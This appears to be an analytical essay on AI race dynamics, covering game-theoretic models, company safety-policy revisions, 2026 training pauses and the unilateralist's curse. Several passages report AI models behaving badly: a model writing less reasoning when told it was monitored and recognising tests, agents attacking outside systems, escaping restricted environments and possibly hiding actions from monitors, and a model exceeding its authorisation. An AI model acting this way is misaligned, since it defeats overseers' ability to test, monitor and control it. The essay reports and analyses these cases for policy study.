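Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety. But in Gan's model, rivals respond to one firm's small cut in speed by slowing down only if the prize is large compared with the rest of the business. If the prize is small, they speed up. A company considering slowing down alone therefore can't tell from theory whether its rivals will slow down or speed up.

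### When carelessness punishes itself

In the main model of *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), disaster strikes only the careless developer. Unsafe developers move s times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability p. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more, as in models of biological evolution, rather than calculate the best one.

In a short race, the final prize can be worth much more than anything earned along the way. If every developer in such a race is unsafe, the prize arrives s times as fast, but each winner loses it with probability p. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe if p is greater than 1 − 1/s.

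The risk must be higher before players actually become safe. Two players of the same kind share the prize, but an unsafe player takes all of it from a safe one. Against one opponent of each kind, an unsafe player therefore wins three times as much as a safe player, and s times as fast. Safe behaviour spreads only if 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means the risk p must be greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

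For developers who gain 50% in speed by cutting corners, these risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, unsafe development spreads and developers collectively prefer it. Above 0.78, safe development spreads without regulation. Between the two, unsafe development spreads even though all developers would be better off if everyone developed safely, and Han and colleagues think regulation is useful only in this range. In a long race, where steady income matters more than a distant prize, safe strategies do much better, and rules that discourage risk can reduce welfare.

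Welfare in this model means the average payoff of the developers. It doesn't count the death of someone killed in an accident at an AI company, so the model can't show that the public would benefit from unsafe development when p is below 0.33. It does show that a rule can be pointless for developers or lower their average payoff if the people who write it misjudge the danger or the length of the race.

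Han's three zones resemble those of Fudenberg and Koh. In both models, a very large danger encourages caution, and a small one makes racing attractive to the developers as a group. In the middle zone, Han's developers drift into unsafe behaviour by copying one another, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sustain restraint if each expects it of the others. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, a credible public agreement might be enough in this zone, whereas Han's model would require enforcement.

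*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* gives this kind of theory some experimental support. Participants played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. They tended to choose unsafe development when they fell behind, and their general appetite for risk did not explain this. They chose it less often when the risk to themselves was high. A laboratory game is a poor substitute for a decision by a company's managers, who have colleagues, lawyers and months to think, but the results suggest that ordinary people respond to a race roughly as assumed in the models.

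### Does safety cost speed, and who pays for a disaster?

All these models assume that safety measures slow development. Some clearly do, such as waiting a week for test results. So does safety research in Gan's model, because it uses chips that could be training stronger models. The assumption is weaker for work that makes a model more reliable, since customers pay for reliability. Carelessness can also slow development, as when OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The models are therefore more convincing about delays and reviews than about precautions that also improve the product.

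Most of these models also assume that a disaster hurts every developer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause (2021)* points out that Armstrong and colleagues give every team a payoff of zero after a disaster, whoever caused it. That fits human extinction but not many smaller disasters. If one company's AI agents crippled the internet for a month, that company might go bankrupt while its rivals took its customers. It would then have more reason to be careful than these models imply. In Gan's model, the risk falls from 75% to 33% when each lab has to account for all the danger from its own research.

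However, Fudenberg and Koh's firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff without counting anyone else's losses. Managers who care about other people would be more cautious than these firms. But even the best outcome for the companies could be too risky for the public, who would bear most of the harm and receive none of the prize.

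### Whether rivals can make a deal

Many company leaders think rivals can't rely on each other to slow down. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. According to Fudenberg and Koh, he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Both men had a commercial interest in sounding responsible, and Hassabis's answer committed him to nothing unless every competitor also paused.

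In theory, a deal can sometimes hold without an enforcer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm can promise to keep pace with safety and to race forever if the other breaks its word. That threat is enough to sustain pacing when the danger is intermediate and cheating is soon visible. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal between rival countries in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This deal needs no enforcer because each country gains more by keeping it than by breaking it.

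Both arrangements depend on detecting a breach, and AI progress is hard to observe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. So the assumption that rivals can't commit is too strong in general, but reasonable for companies that keep their best models secret.

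The models also leave out the mistakes described in premise 2. In the example with boundaries at 0.5 and 1, suppose the true hazard is 1.2 but both firms estimate it at 0.9. Correctly informed firms would not race at all times, but these two might. An error can make a safe rivalry dangerous, even if competition did not cause the error. The other half of premise 3 is that hurried staff overlook more, which models of perfectly rational firms can't test.

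### The race to the top

Amodei argues in his theory of a "Race to the Top" that competition doesn't have to reward carelessness. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

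Armstrong's model can be adapted to include a reward for safety. Suppose that safer teams attract recruits and customers, who restore half of the score that a team loses through its precautions. Cutting safety then improves a team's chance of winning only half as much. For five teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals', with μ = 2 and e = 1, equilibrium safety doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, and the risk falls from 60% to 20%. If the reward were larger than the loss, no team would gain anything by cutting safety. The theory is therefore coherent, but its effect depends on how large the reward is.

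Amodei does not measure this effect, and his evidence comes from conversations with people who chose his company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters. Recruits and customers can also reward only what they can see, which may include a published safety policy but not whether anyone read a test report to the end.

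Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, which induces other companies to join both races. He also considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the trade-off is a bad one. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that a leading company can do more to pull others upward, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, and he thinks the theory still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front.

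Amodei's test is whether Anthropic makes the overall risk lower than it would be without the company. Gan's figures give a rough idea of how hard that test is to pass. Two racing labs that spend 5% of their compute on safety face a 53% risk. Adding a third lab raises the risk to 75%. If the newcomer then inspires all three to spend 25% on safety, the risk falls to 54%. On these assumptions, a company that persuaded its whole industry to raise safety spending fivefold would only roughly offset the risk it added by joining the race. The outcome would be better if its example also led the others to slow down, or if its safety research were unusually productive and it shared the results.

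## Whether developers have hurried or held back

In most models of an AI race, developers cut corners when their rivals are close, and a company that slows down alone falls behind. What leading companies did in 2025 and 2026 partly fits these models. They gave testers less time and loosened their own safety rules. But they also stopped training several times, and Anthropic put off a new model even though it said nothing had gone wrong.

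### Less time for tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities. Two years earlier, testers had months to examine GPT-4. The newspaper's anonymous sources blamed competition. One of them, who had tested GPT-4, said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the tests. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating its tests.

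Both accounts may be true. Automation speeds up tests that somebody has already designed, but people still need time to think of new ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb made a mistake because they left something out, and faster calculation wouldn't have helped them. A company without rivals would probably have automated its tests too, but it could have spent the time it saved looking for abilities it did not expect. Competition is therefore a likely cause of the short deadlines, though the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

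OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), the researchers who ran its safety tests found that Astra could recognise a test about half the time. When they told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. The researchers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, but the company released it anyway. 80,000 Hours reports their verdict in a single sentence, without naming or quoting them, so it is hard to judge how serious their doubts were.

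Their doubts are easier to explain. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 of every 100 real tasks, but always behaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, it will misbehave in only five of every 100 tests. Testers could count only the tests it failed to recognise, but one of the main ways to identify these is to read the model's reasoning, and Astra wrote less reasoning when it knew someone would read it.

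OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but a better defence of the release is that doubt about a test is not evidence of danger, and that a developer might wait years for tests that no model could recognise as tests. OpenAI also hosts Astra, so it can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Still, this defence puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to wait, as NASA did the night before *Challenger* launched.

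80,000 Hours thinks competition explains why companies don't wait. Every week a company holds back, a rival can release something better and win over its customers, investors and researchers. That gives OpenAI a motive to hurry but doesn't show that the company acted on it, and OpenAI had delayed its largest training run only weeks earlier. A company with no rivals would also want to earn money from a finished model, so it might have released Astra too, perhaps after more testing.

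### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. 80,000 Hours paraphrases the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which leaves out these conditions.

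Even a developer with no interest in winning could defend this clause, because once a dangerous system is freely available, strict safeguards on a similar one protect fewer people. But if every careful company adopted the clause, the least careful company could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own. The clause would be pointless for a company without rivals, so competition is certainly the reason it exists. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of it, so outsiders should be able to tell if it ever affects a decision.

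Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had required it to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this rule with more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause under the new policy if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

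The leader behaves much like this in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a team that knows its rivals' capabilities can be more cautious the further ahead it is. In 2026, an AI model typically held first place for about seven weeks, so few companies could count on keeping a significant lead for long.

By Anthropic's own account, competition was part of the reason it replaced its old rule. It was probably not the only reason, because nobody can be certain that a frontier model is safe, and a company without rivals might also have found the old rule unworkable. But such a company would have had no reason to make pausing depend on whether it was ahead of competitors. The explanation is also convenient for Anthropic, because blaming rivals makes its decision look forced.

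### How many companies moved the goalposts?

*If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion article in The Business Times, claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for when a model requires caution, then moved those thresholds as competition grew.

The number probably comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies of 12 companies. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the 12. METR counted companies that had thresholds, not companies that had changed them.

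The phrase about goalposts matches a different study. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that evaluators for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts". The best-supported number of companies is therefore four rather than nine.

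Even the figure of four depends on judgement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mainly from public documents, and that only five of the companies completed the Future of Life Institute's survey. No company scored above a C+. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

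Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured the changes more systematically by following 710 commitments through 12 revisions of company frameworks. Of the changes, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' summaries failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of its recent revisions that show every change, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Only seven of the 12 companies had issued more than one labelled version of their framework, which is another reason to doubt that nine had moved their thresholds.

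The 75% may be too high, because Zhu counted a commitment as weakened when it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. A system built on Claude, whose developer is one of the companies in the study, did most of the first round of coding, and no other person coded the changes independently.

A weaker commitment can also be a better one if the company has learned that the old version did not work. Stelling and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* that outsiders can't tell such an improvement from backsliding unless companies list their changes. Zhu's figures also don't show that competition caused the changes. The timing of the changes might provide evidence of that, for instance if companies tended to weaken their rules just after a rival caught up.

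Critics tend to blame the system instead of the managers. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, thinks companies that write their own rules and judge their own performance will predictably weaken those rules under market pressure, even if nobody is negligent. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, take a similar view, citing 43 runs of Intelligence Rising, a simulation exercise in which racing raised the chance of a safety or geopolitical failure. But the results of such exercises depend on what their designers and players already believe about races.

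### What insiders believe

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining there and at OpenAI for three years, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). In his statement, quoted in part in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He also claimed that executives try to sound sensible in the press but admit in private that they are afraid.

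Coxon anticipated the question of why people who fear AI go on building it. In a passage quoted by TheWrap, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no one else would act responsibly.

According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff mind losing because they think a rival's AI would be more dangerous than their own. This resembles enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If Coxon is right, the company would have much less reason to hurry if its rivals disappeared or it came to trust them.

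Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, publicly agreed that staff believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). TheWrap reports that he also thought Anthropic was "trying its best" and that present models posed little risk. He worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, and admitted that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning it.

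Hubinger's claim that Anthropic is trying its best is compatible with Coxon's claim that the race is reckless. Sharma and Monalisa, writing in The Indian Express, observe that each company can consider itself responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible. They ask why companies that gain from moving first should decide how fast to go.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, rejects the terms of this debate. She thinks talk of apocalypse or redemption distracts from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich. This is a fair warning about executives who advertise their products' power by describing how dangerous they are, but it applies less well to an employee who gives up his job. Haste could also worsen the harms she worries about.

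Coxon's resignation is good evidence that at least some staff think they are in a race. It is weaker evidence that the race changed any particular decision, since a pretraining researcher may not know how managers set a launch date. Hubinger confirmed that his colleagues are afraid, but not that they are cutting corners.

### Pauses and delays

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced or made at least five decisions to hold work back.

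| Decision | Trigger | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's skill at hacking | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | No figure |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and riskier training (summer) | Apparently its models' break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks for the training | No figure |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | No figure |
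| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in internal safety tests | Open-ended | Loss of a planned October release |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | No figure; more than 100 staff moved |

80,000 Hours describes the August pause as a response to the discovery that Astra was extremely good at hacking, while Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) places it among OpenAI's reforms after the attack. Both reasons probably played a part. The agents had attacked OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face, so the company had a selfish reason to contain them, even if it had no rivals.

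Anthropic also held work back that summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April, as Fortune (2026) reports, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. The two companies slowed parts of their work around the same time, but each had its own incidents to deal with, and there is no sign that either was following the other.

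OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, resuming training and internal use of its frontier models, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public statements could have thought the pause was still in force.

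OpenAI had used the time to task teams of AI agents with breaking out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and barred internet access during training. It says the agents found no easy route to the internet that also hid their activity from its monitors.

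OpenAI itself decided when its repairs were good enough. In October METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found other weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

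The pause seems to have been worthwhile, given how much was found in 11 days. The findings also reflect badly on the earlier schedule, because some of these flaws had presumably been there while OpenAI was training capable agents, and it could have run the same search before the September escape.

GPT-6.1 Astra is different because a test came before any known harm. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, and OpenAI gave up its planned October release. Safety tests are meant to prevent such releases, but after a summer of break-ins OpenAI also had an unusually strong commercial reason not to sell an agent that exceeded its instructions, because customers might have avoided it.

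Anthropic's delay is the best evidence that a company will hold back without being frightened into it. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the company to move the start of pretraining from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and was moving over 100 more employees to safety projects. It also set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026).

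Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay seems to have cost Anthropic little at first. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company's recently listed shares were up 8% when it announced the delay. The rise may have had other causes, but the news evidently did not alarm investors. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, though he gives no amounts in that passage.

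A delay in pretraining doesn't stop a company from improving or selling the models it already has. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in a widely used index in the same month. A leading company accepting a delay again fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues. It is unknown whether Anthropic would have accepted the same delay if it had been in third place.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's September essay on pacing, as The Business Times notes, but no rival is known to have matched OpenAI's September pause or Anthropic's delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune, welcomed the summer's pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventative controls were still missing.

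### What they would have done without rivals

The evidence of haste and of restraint comes from different kinds of decision. Companies loosened general promises, and in two cases they named competitors as a reason. They slowed down over particular faults. Of the five decisions in the table, three followed an incident and the other two followed months of incidents.

Without rivals, OpenAI would almost certainly still have paused after its agents broke out, but it might have stayed paused longer, perhaps until METR and Redwood had checked its repairs. Anthropic might have kept some form of its pledge, and testers might have had more time. In all these cases, competition seems to affect how cautious a company is more than whether it is cautious at all. This supports the part of premise 3 about accepting more risk. The part about making more mistakes has less support, because nobody has publicly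 traced a particular error to a deadline set with a rival in mind.

Companies could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing, for each model, how much testing time they planned, how much testers got, and whether the launch date moved after a rival's announcement. Competition would be the obvious explanation if testing time shrank mostly when a rival was about to launch, whereas a steady decline regardless of what rivals did would make OpenAI's explanation that testing had become more efficient more convincing.

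Restraint that follows accidents is useful while the accidents are small, but it can't protect anyone from a first accident that is irreversible. Such restraint fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that danger can restrain firms when it threatens the firms themselves.

The pauses of 2026 also set companies back less than similar pauses may later. 80,000 Hours points out that a company that stops for a month today falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI could do all the work of AI research, the rival might make several months' progress in that time. If that AI worked five times as fast as today's researchers, a company that paused for 11 days would fall behind by 55 days of progress at today's pace, which is longer than a leading model has typically stayed in first place. A company that was willing to stop for 11 days in September 2026 might not be willing to fall that far behind.

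## Whether fewer or more decision-makers would be safer

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it could not stop a rival from releasing something equally risky. One company's restraint protects the public only if every other company that could release such a system also holds back. This complicates the complaint that too few people decide, because each new developer is one more that might go ahead with a risky release.

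### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several well-meaning people can do something harmful alone, the chance that somebody does it rises with their number. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse and illustrates it with the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

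Suppose n developers are considering a step that is in fact dangerous, and each independently misjudges it as safe with probability p. All of them hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 5% with one developer, 23% with five and 40% with ten. The risk rises even though the ten are no more careless than the one, because the most optimistic developer decides for everyone, and the most optimistic of ten people is more likely to be wrong than a person picked at random. Economists call the equivalent problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the person who has overestimated the prize most.

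Nobody in this model is selfish or minds who goes first. The curse would therefore remain even if competitive haste disappeared.

How often people misjudge a step depends on how bad it is and how hard it is to assess. Bostrom and colleagues assume that each person's estimate of a step's value equals the true value plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has a 16% chance of thinking the step worthwhile, and the chance that at least one of four people takes it is about 50%. If the true value is −3, the chance that any of the four takes it is under 1%.

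So the curse is weak when a step is obviously terrible, but the danger may not be obvious. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that rare disasters leave little data, so people rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions. Opinions about AI vary in this way. Some of Anthropic's staff believe AI could kill everyone, while Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown, according to the American broadcaster TVW.

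### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could take or block a step alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse.

One way to follow the principle is to share evidence before acting. If five developers compared test results before any of them released a model, a developer that had missed a danger might learn of it. They could still disagree, and some results are dangerous to spread.

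Alternatively, each developer could assume that it is the most optimistic of the group and discount its own estimate. In a version of the model where good and bad steps are equally common, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1. Developers could do this without communicating, but few people can do the calculation, and a developer may not know how many others could take the same step.

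People can also obey a group decision that they privately disagree with. In the model, a majority vote of five people does almost as well as someone who knows the true value. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until scientists had discussed the risks together. The halt lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California produced guidelines.

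Holding a vote requires deciding who can vote. If only those able to take the step can vote, everyone who thought the technology too dangerous to develop is left out. For example, a scientist who had refused to build frontier models would have no say in a vote among frontier developers on whether to release one. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine three actors, two of whom favour a step that nearly all of the millions affected oppose. They leave open whether those millions should vote too, but anyone who accepts the argument from consent would think they should.

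### Objections to conformity

*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the curse assumes people naively follow their own judgement. A rational person would notice that her choice matters only if everyone else has held back, which suggests they all saw something wrong with the step. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody acts, and other people's restraint is no longer evidence against the step. The solution is for each person who favours the step to take it only some of the time.

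The post gives the example of 15 people whose judgement is right 75% of the time. Each person who favours the step should take it with a probability of about 15%. By the post's formulas, somebody in the group would then take a harmful step 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all followed their own judgement. The group would miss a beneficial step 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time with either kind of step.

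Rational people suffer less from the curse but would still do far better by voting. AI companies can learn less from one another's restraint than people in the model can, because a rival that hasn't released a system may not have finished it.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a different objection, based on the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so Ellsberg would have lost a vote among them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform and that more pressure would hold back progress. A strict rule of conformity might also silence an AI company employee who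 acts alone to warn the public about an unsafe model.

The post accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but considers well-meaning people a minor factor there. AI may be different, since a company that publishes a biological model to help doctors can also help a terrorist. Restricting the principle to decisive power would answer much of the historical objection, because neither Semmelweis's hand-washing nor Ellsberg's leak threatened everyone with irreversible harm.

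Armstrong doubts that the curse needs special attention where institutions already catch mistakes. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should send it on for testing even if a computer has flagged possible side effects, because the later trials are meant to find them. He thinks the curse matters most for unlikely disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and in 2016 he put future AI in all three categories. The drug example applies to releasing an AI model only if someone else can still block the release after the developer approves it.

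### Acting alone and having to agree

People who ask for more decision-makers may want either of two opposite changes. Another company with its own frontier model can go ahead alone, which makes a mistaken decision to proceed more likely. If a regulator or outside reviewer has a veto, nobody can go ahead without its agreement, so a mistaken refusal becomes more likely. The UN Security Council often has this problem, because any of its five permanent members can block a resolution that all the others support.

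Suppose that each decision-maker has a 5% chance of judging a dangerous step safe and a 5% chance of judging a good step dangerous, and that these mistakes are independent.

| Who decides | Chance that a dangerous step goes ahead | Chance that nobody takes a good step |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 5% | 5% |
| Any of five can act alone | 23% | 1 in 3 million |
| All five must agree | 1 in 3 million | 23% |
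| Majority of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Any of ten can act alone | 40% | Almost zero |
| All ten must agree | Almost zero | 40% |

The best rule depends on how common dangerous steps are and how much harm they do. Suppose one proposed step in ten is dangerous, and taking it is 1,000 times as bad as missing a good one. If missing a good step counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm per proposal is 23 when any of five developers can act alone, 5 when one developer decides, 0.2 when all five must agree, and 0.12 under majority rule. Unanimity does less expected harm than majority rule only if taking a dangerous step is more than about 1,750 times as bad as missing a good one. A step that might kill billions could easily exceed that ratio. But if the good step is a cure for a common disease, blocking it also leads to many deaths, which lowers the ratio.

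Real mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose all five decision-makers miss the danger together 2% of the time, perhaps because they use the same faulty test, and each makes enough separate mistakes to be wrong 5% of the time overall. Compared with independent mistakes, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 23% to 16%, so the unilateralist's curse is milder. But the chance that all five approve a dangerous step rises from one in 3 million to one in 50.

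Additional reviewers help much less if they share the developer's blind spots. NASA's reviews before the *Challenger* launch had this weakness. One reviewer who designs new tests may catch more errors than several who only read the developer's report.

### Competing companies and published weights

Each of today's frontier developers can act alone unless a government steps in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the three people who described the unilateralist's curse, has since made a case for leaving development to companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that the host government regulate the companies and that people and governments around the world, including America's rivals, be encouraged to buy shares in them. He thinks this would spread the profits and give other countries less reason to race.

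Bostrom does not take sides on whether there should be one such company or several. If AI is much like other technologies, he writes, competition should bring faster progress and more benefit to consumers. But competition also makes it harder for any one company to hold back.

Selling shares worldwide would not reduce the number of companies that can act alone. It might also do little to change who controls each company. In Bostrom's illustration, founders could hold a class of shares with 1,000 votes each, compared with one vote for an ordinary share.

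LeCun worries more about too few developers than too many. TVW quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger" because all the information people receive will come through AI. Publishing model weights lets people use systems that the largest companies do not control, and lets outsiders look for faults the developer missed.

This is a good argument for publishing most models, but it is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Once one company decides alone to publish the weights, every user can act alone too. If 1,000 groups each had a one in 1,000 chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. The unilateralist's curse also assumes that everyone means well, and some of those groups might not.

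Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work on deep learning, disagrees with him about extreme risks but shares some of his fear of concentrated power. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) wants researchers who develop defences against dangerous AI to keep their methods secret, but he warns that licensing rules and limits on open-source release could give a few permitted laboratories "dangerously excessive power". He therefore thinks that if only a few laboratories are allowed to work on the most dangerous systems, their mission and governance become crucial.

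### One national project

A single national project could pause without losing ground to domestic rivals, because it would have none. But when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, it wanted America to race to AGI. That aim gives little reason to expect the program to pause.

Rendall and colleagues object that at most one country can win such a race, and it might not be the United States. They also fear that a race could start a war or end in humans losing control of AI. They think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American project might provoke the competition it was meant to win. If five countries each ran a project and could act alone, the chance of a wrong "yes" would return to 23%.

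Even without foreign rivals, one project would be what Bengio calls a single point of failure. If its leaders misjudged a danger, no other body would have the power to stop them or the technology to respond. Anyone who wanted to control AI would also need to capture only one organisation. Bengio adds that if a single democracy controlled the most advanced AI and then stopped being a democracy, all of humanity could be in danger.

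In the table, one honest project has a 5% chance of approving a dangerous step, compared with 23% for five companies. If whoever captured the project would always ignore the danger, the project would lose its advantage once the chance of capture exceeded about 19%. This rough comparison leaves out other things a captured project might do, such as helping the people who captured it stay in power.

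In Hadshar's fictional scenario, fear of China leads the US government to merge all American AI development into a secret programme, Project Fortress, run by a council of officials and company executives. The leading company, Apex, gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the AI systems that advise the council, whose advice is subtly biased towards Apex. Although nine people make the decisions, they all get their information through Apex's systems. The council therefore makes the problem of shared mistakes worse, because Apex now benefits from them.

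Bostrom objects to a national project mainly because it would exclude most of humanity. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so the other 95.8% would have no ownership or influence. Even most Americans might have little control. Harry Truman, President Roosevelt's vice president, learned of the Manhattan Project only after Roosevelt died.

Bostrom compares his plan for worldwide share ownership with an American project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to nearly 1 (one person has everything). He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for his plan and gets 0.96 for the American project, even if every American had an equal stake. The difference is small, and both figures describe extreme inequality. Share ownership would also give the rich the most influence, while under an American project, Americans would at least have a vote whether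 or not they owned shares.

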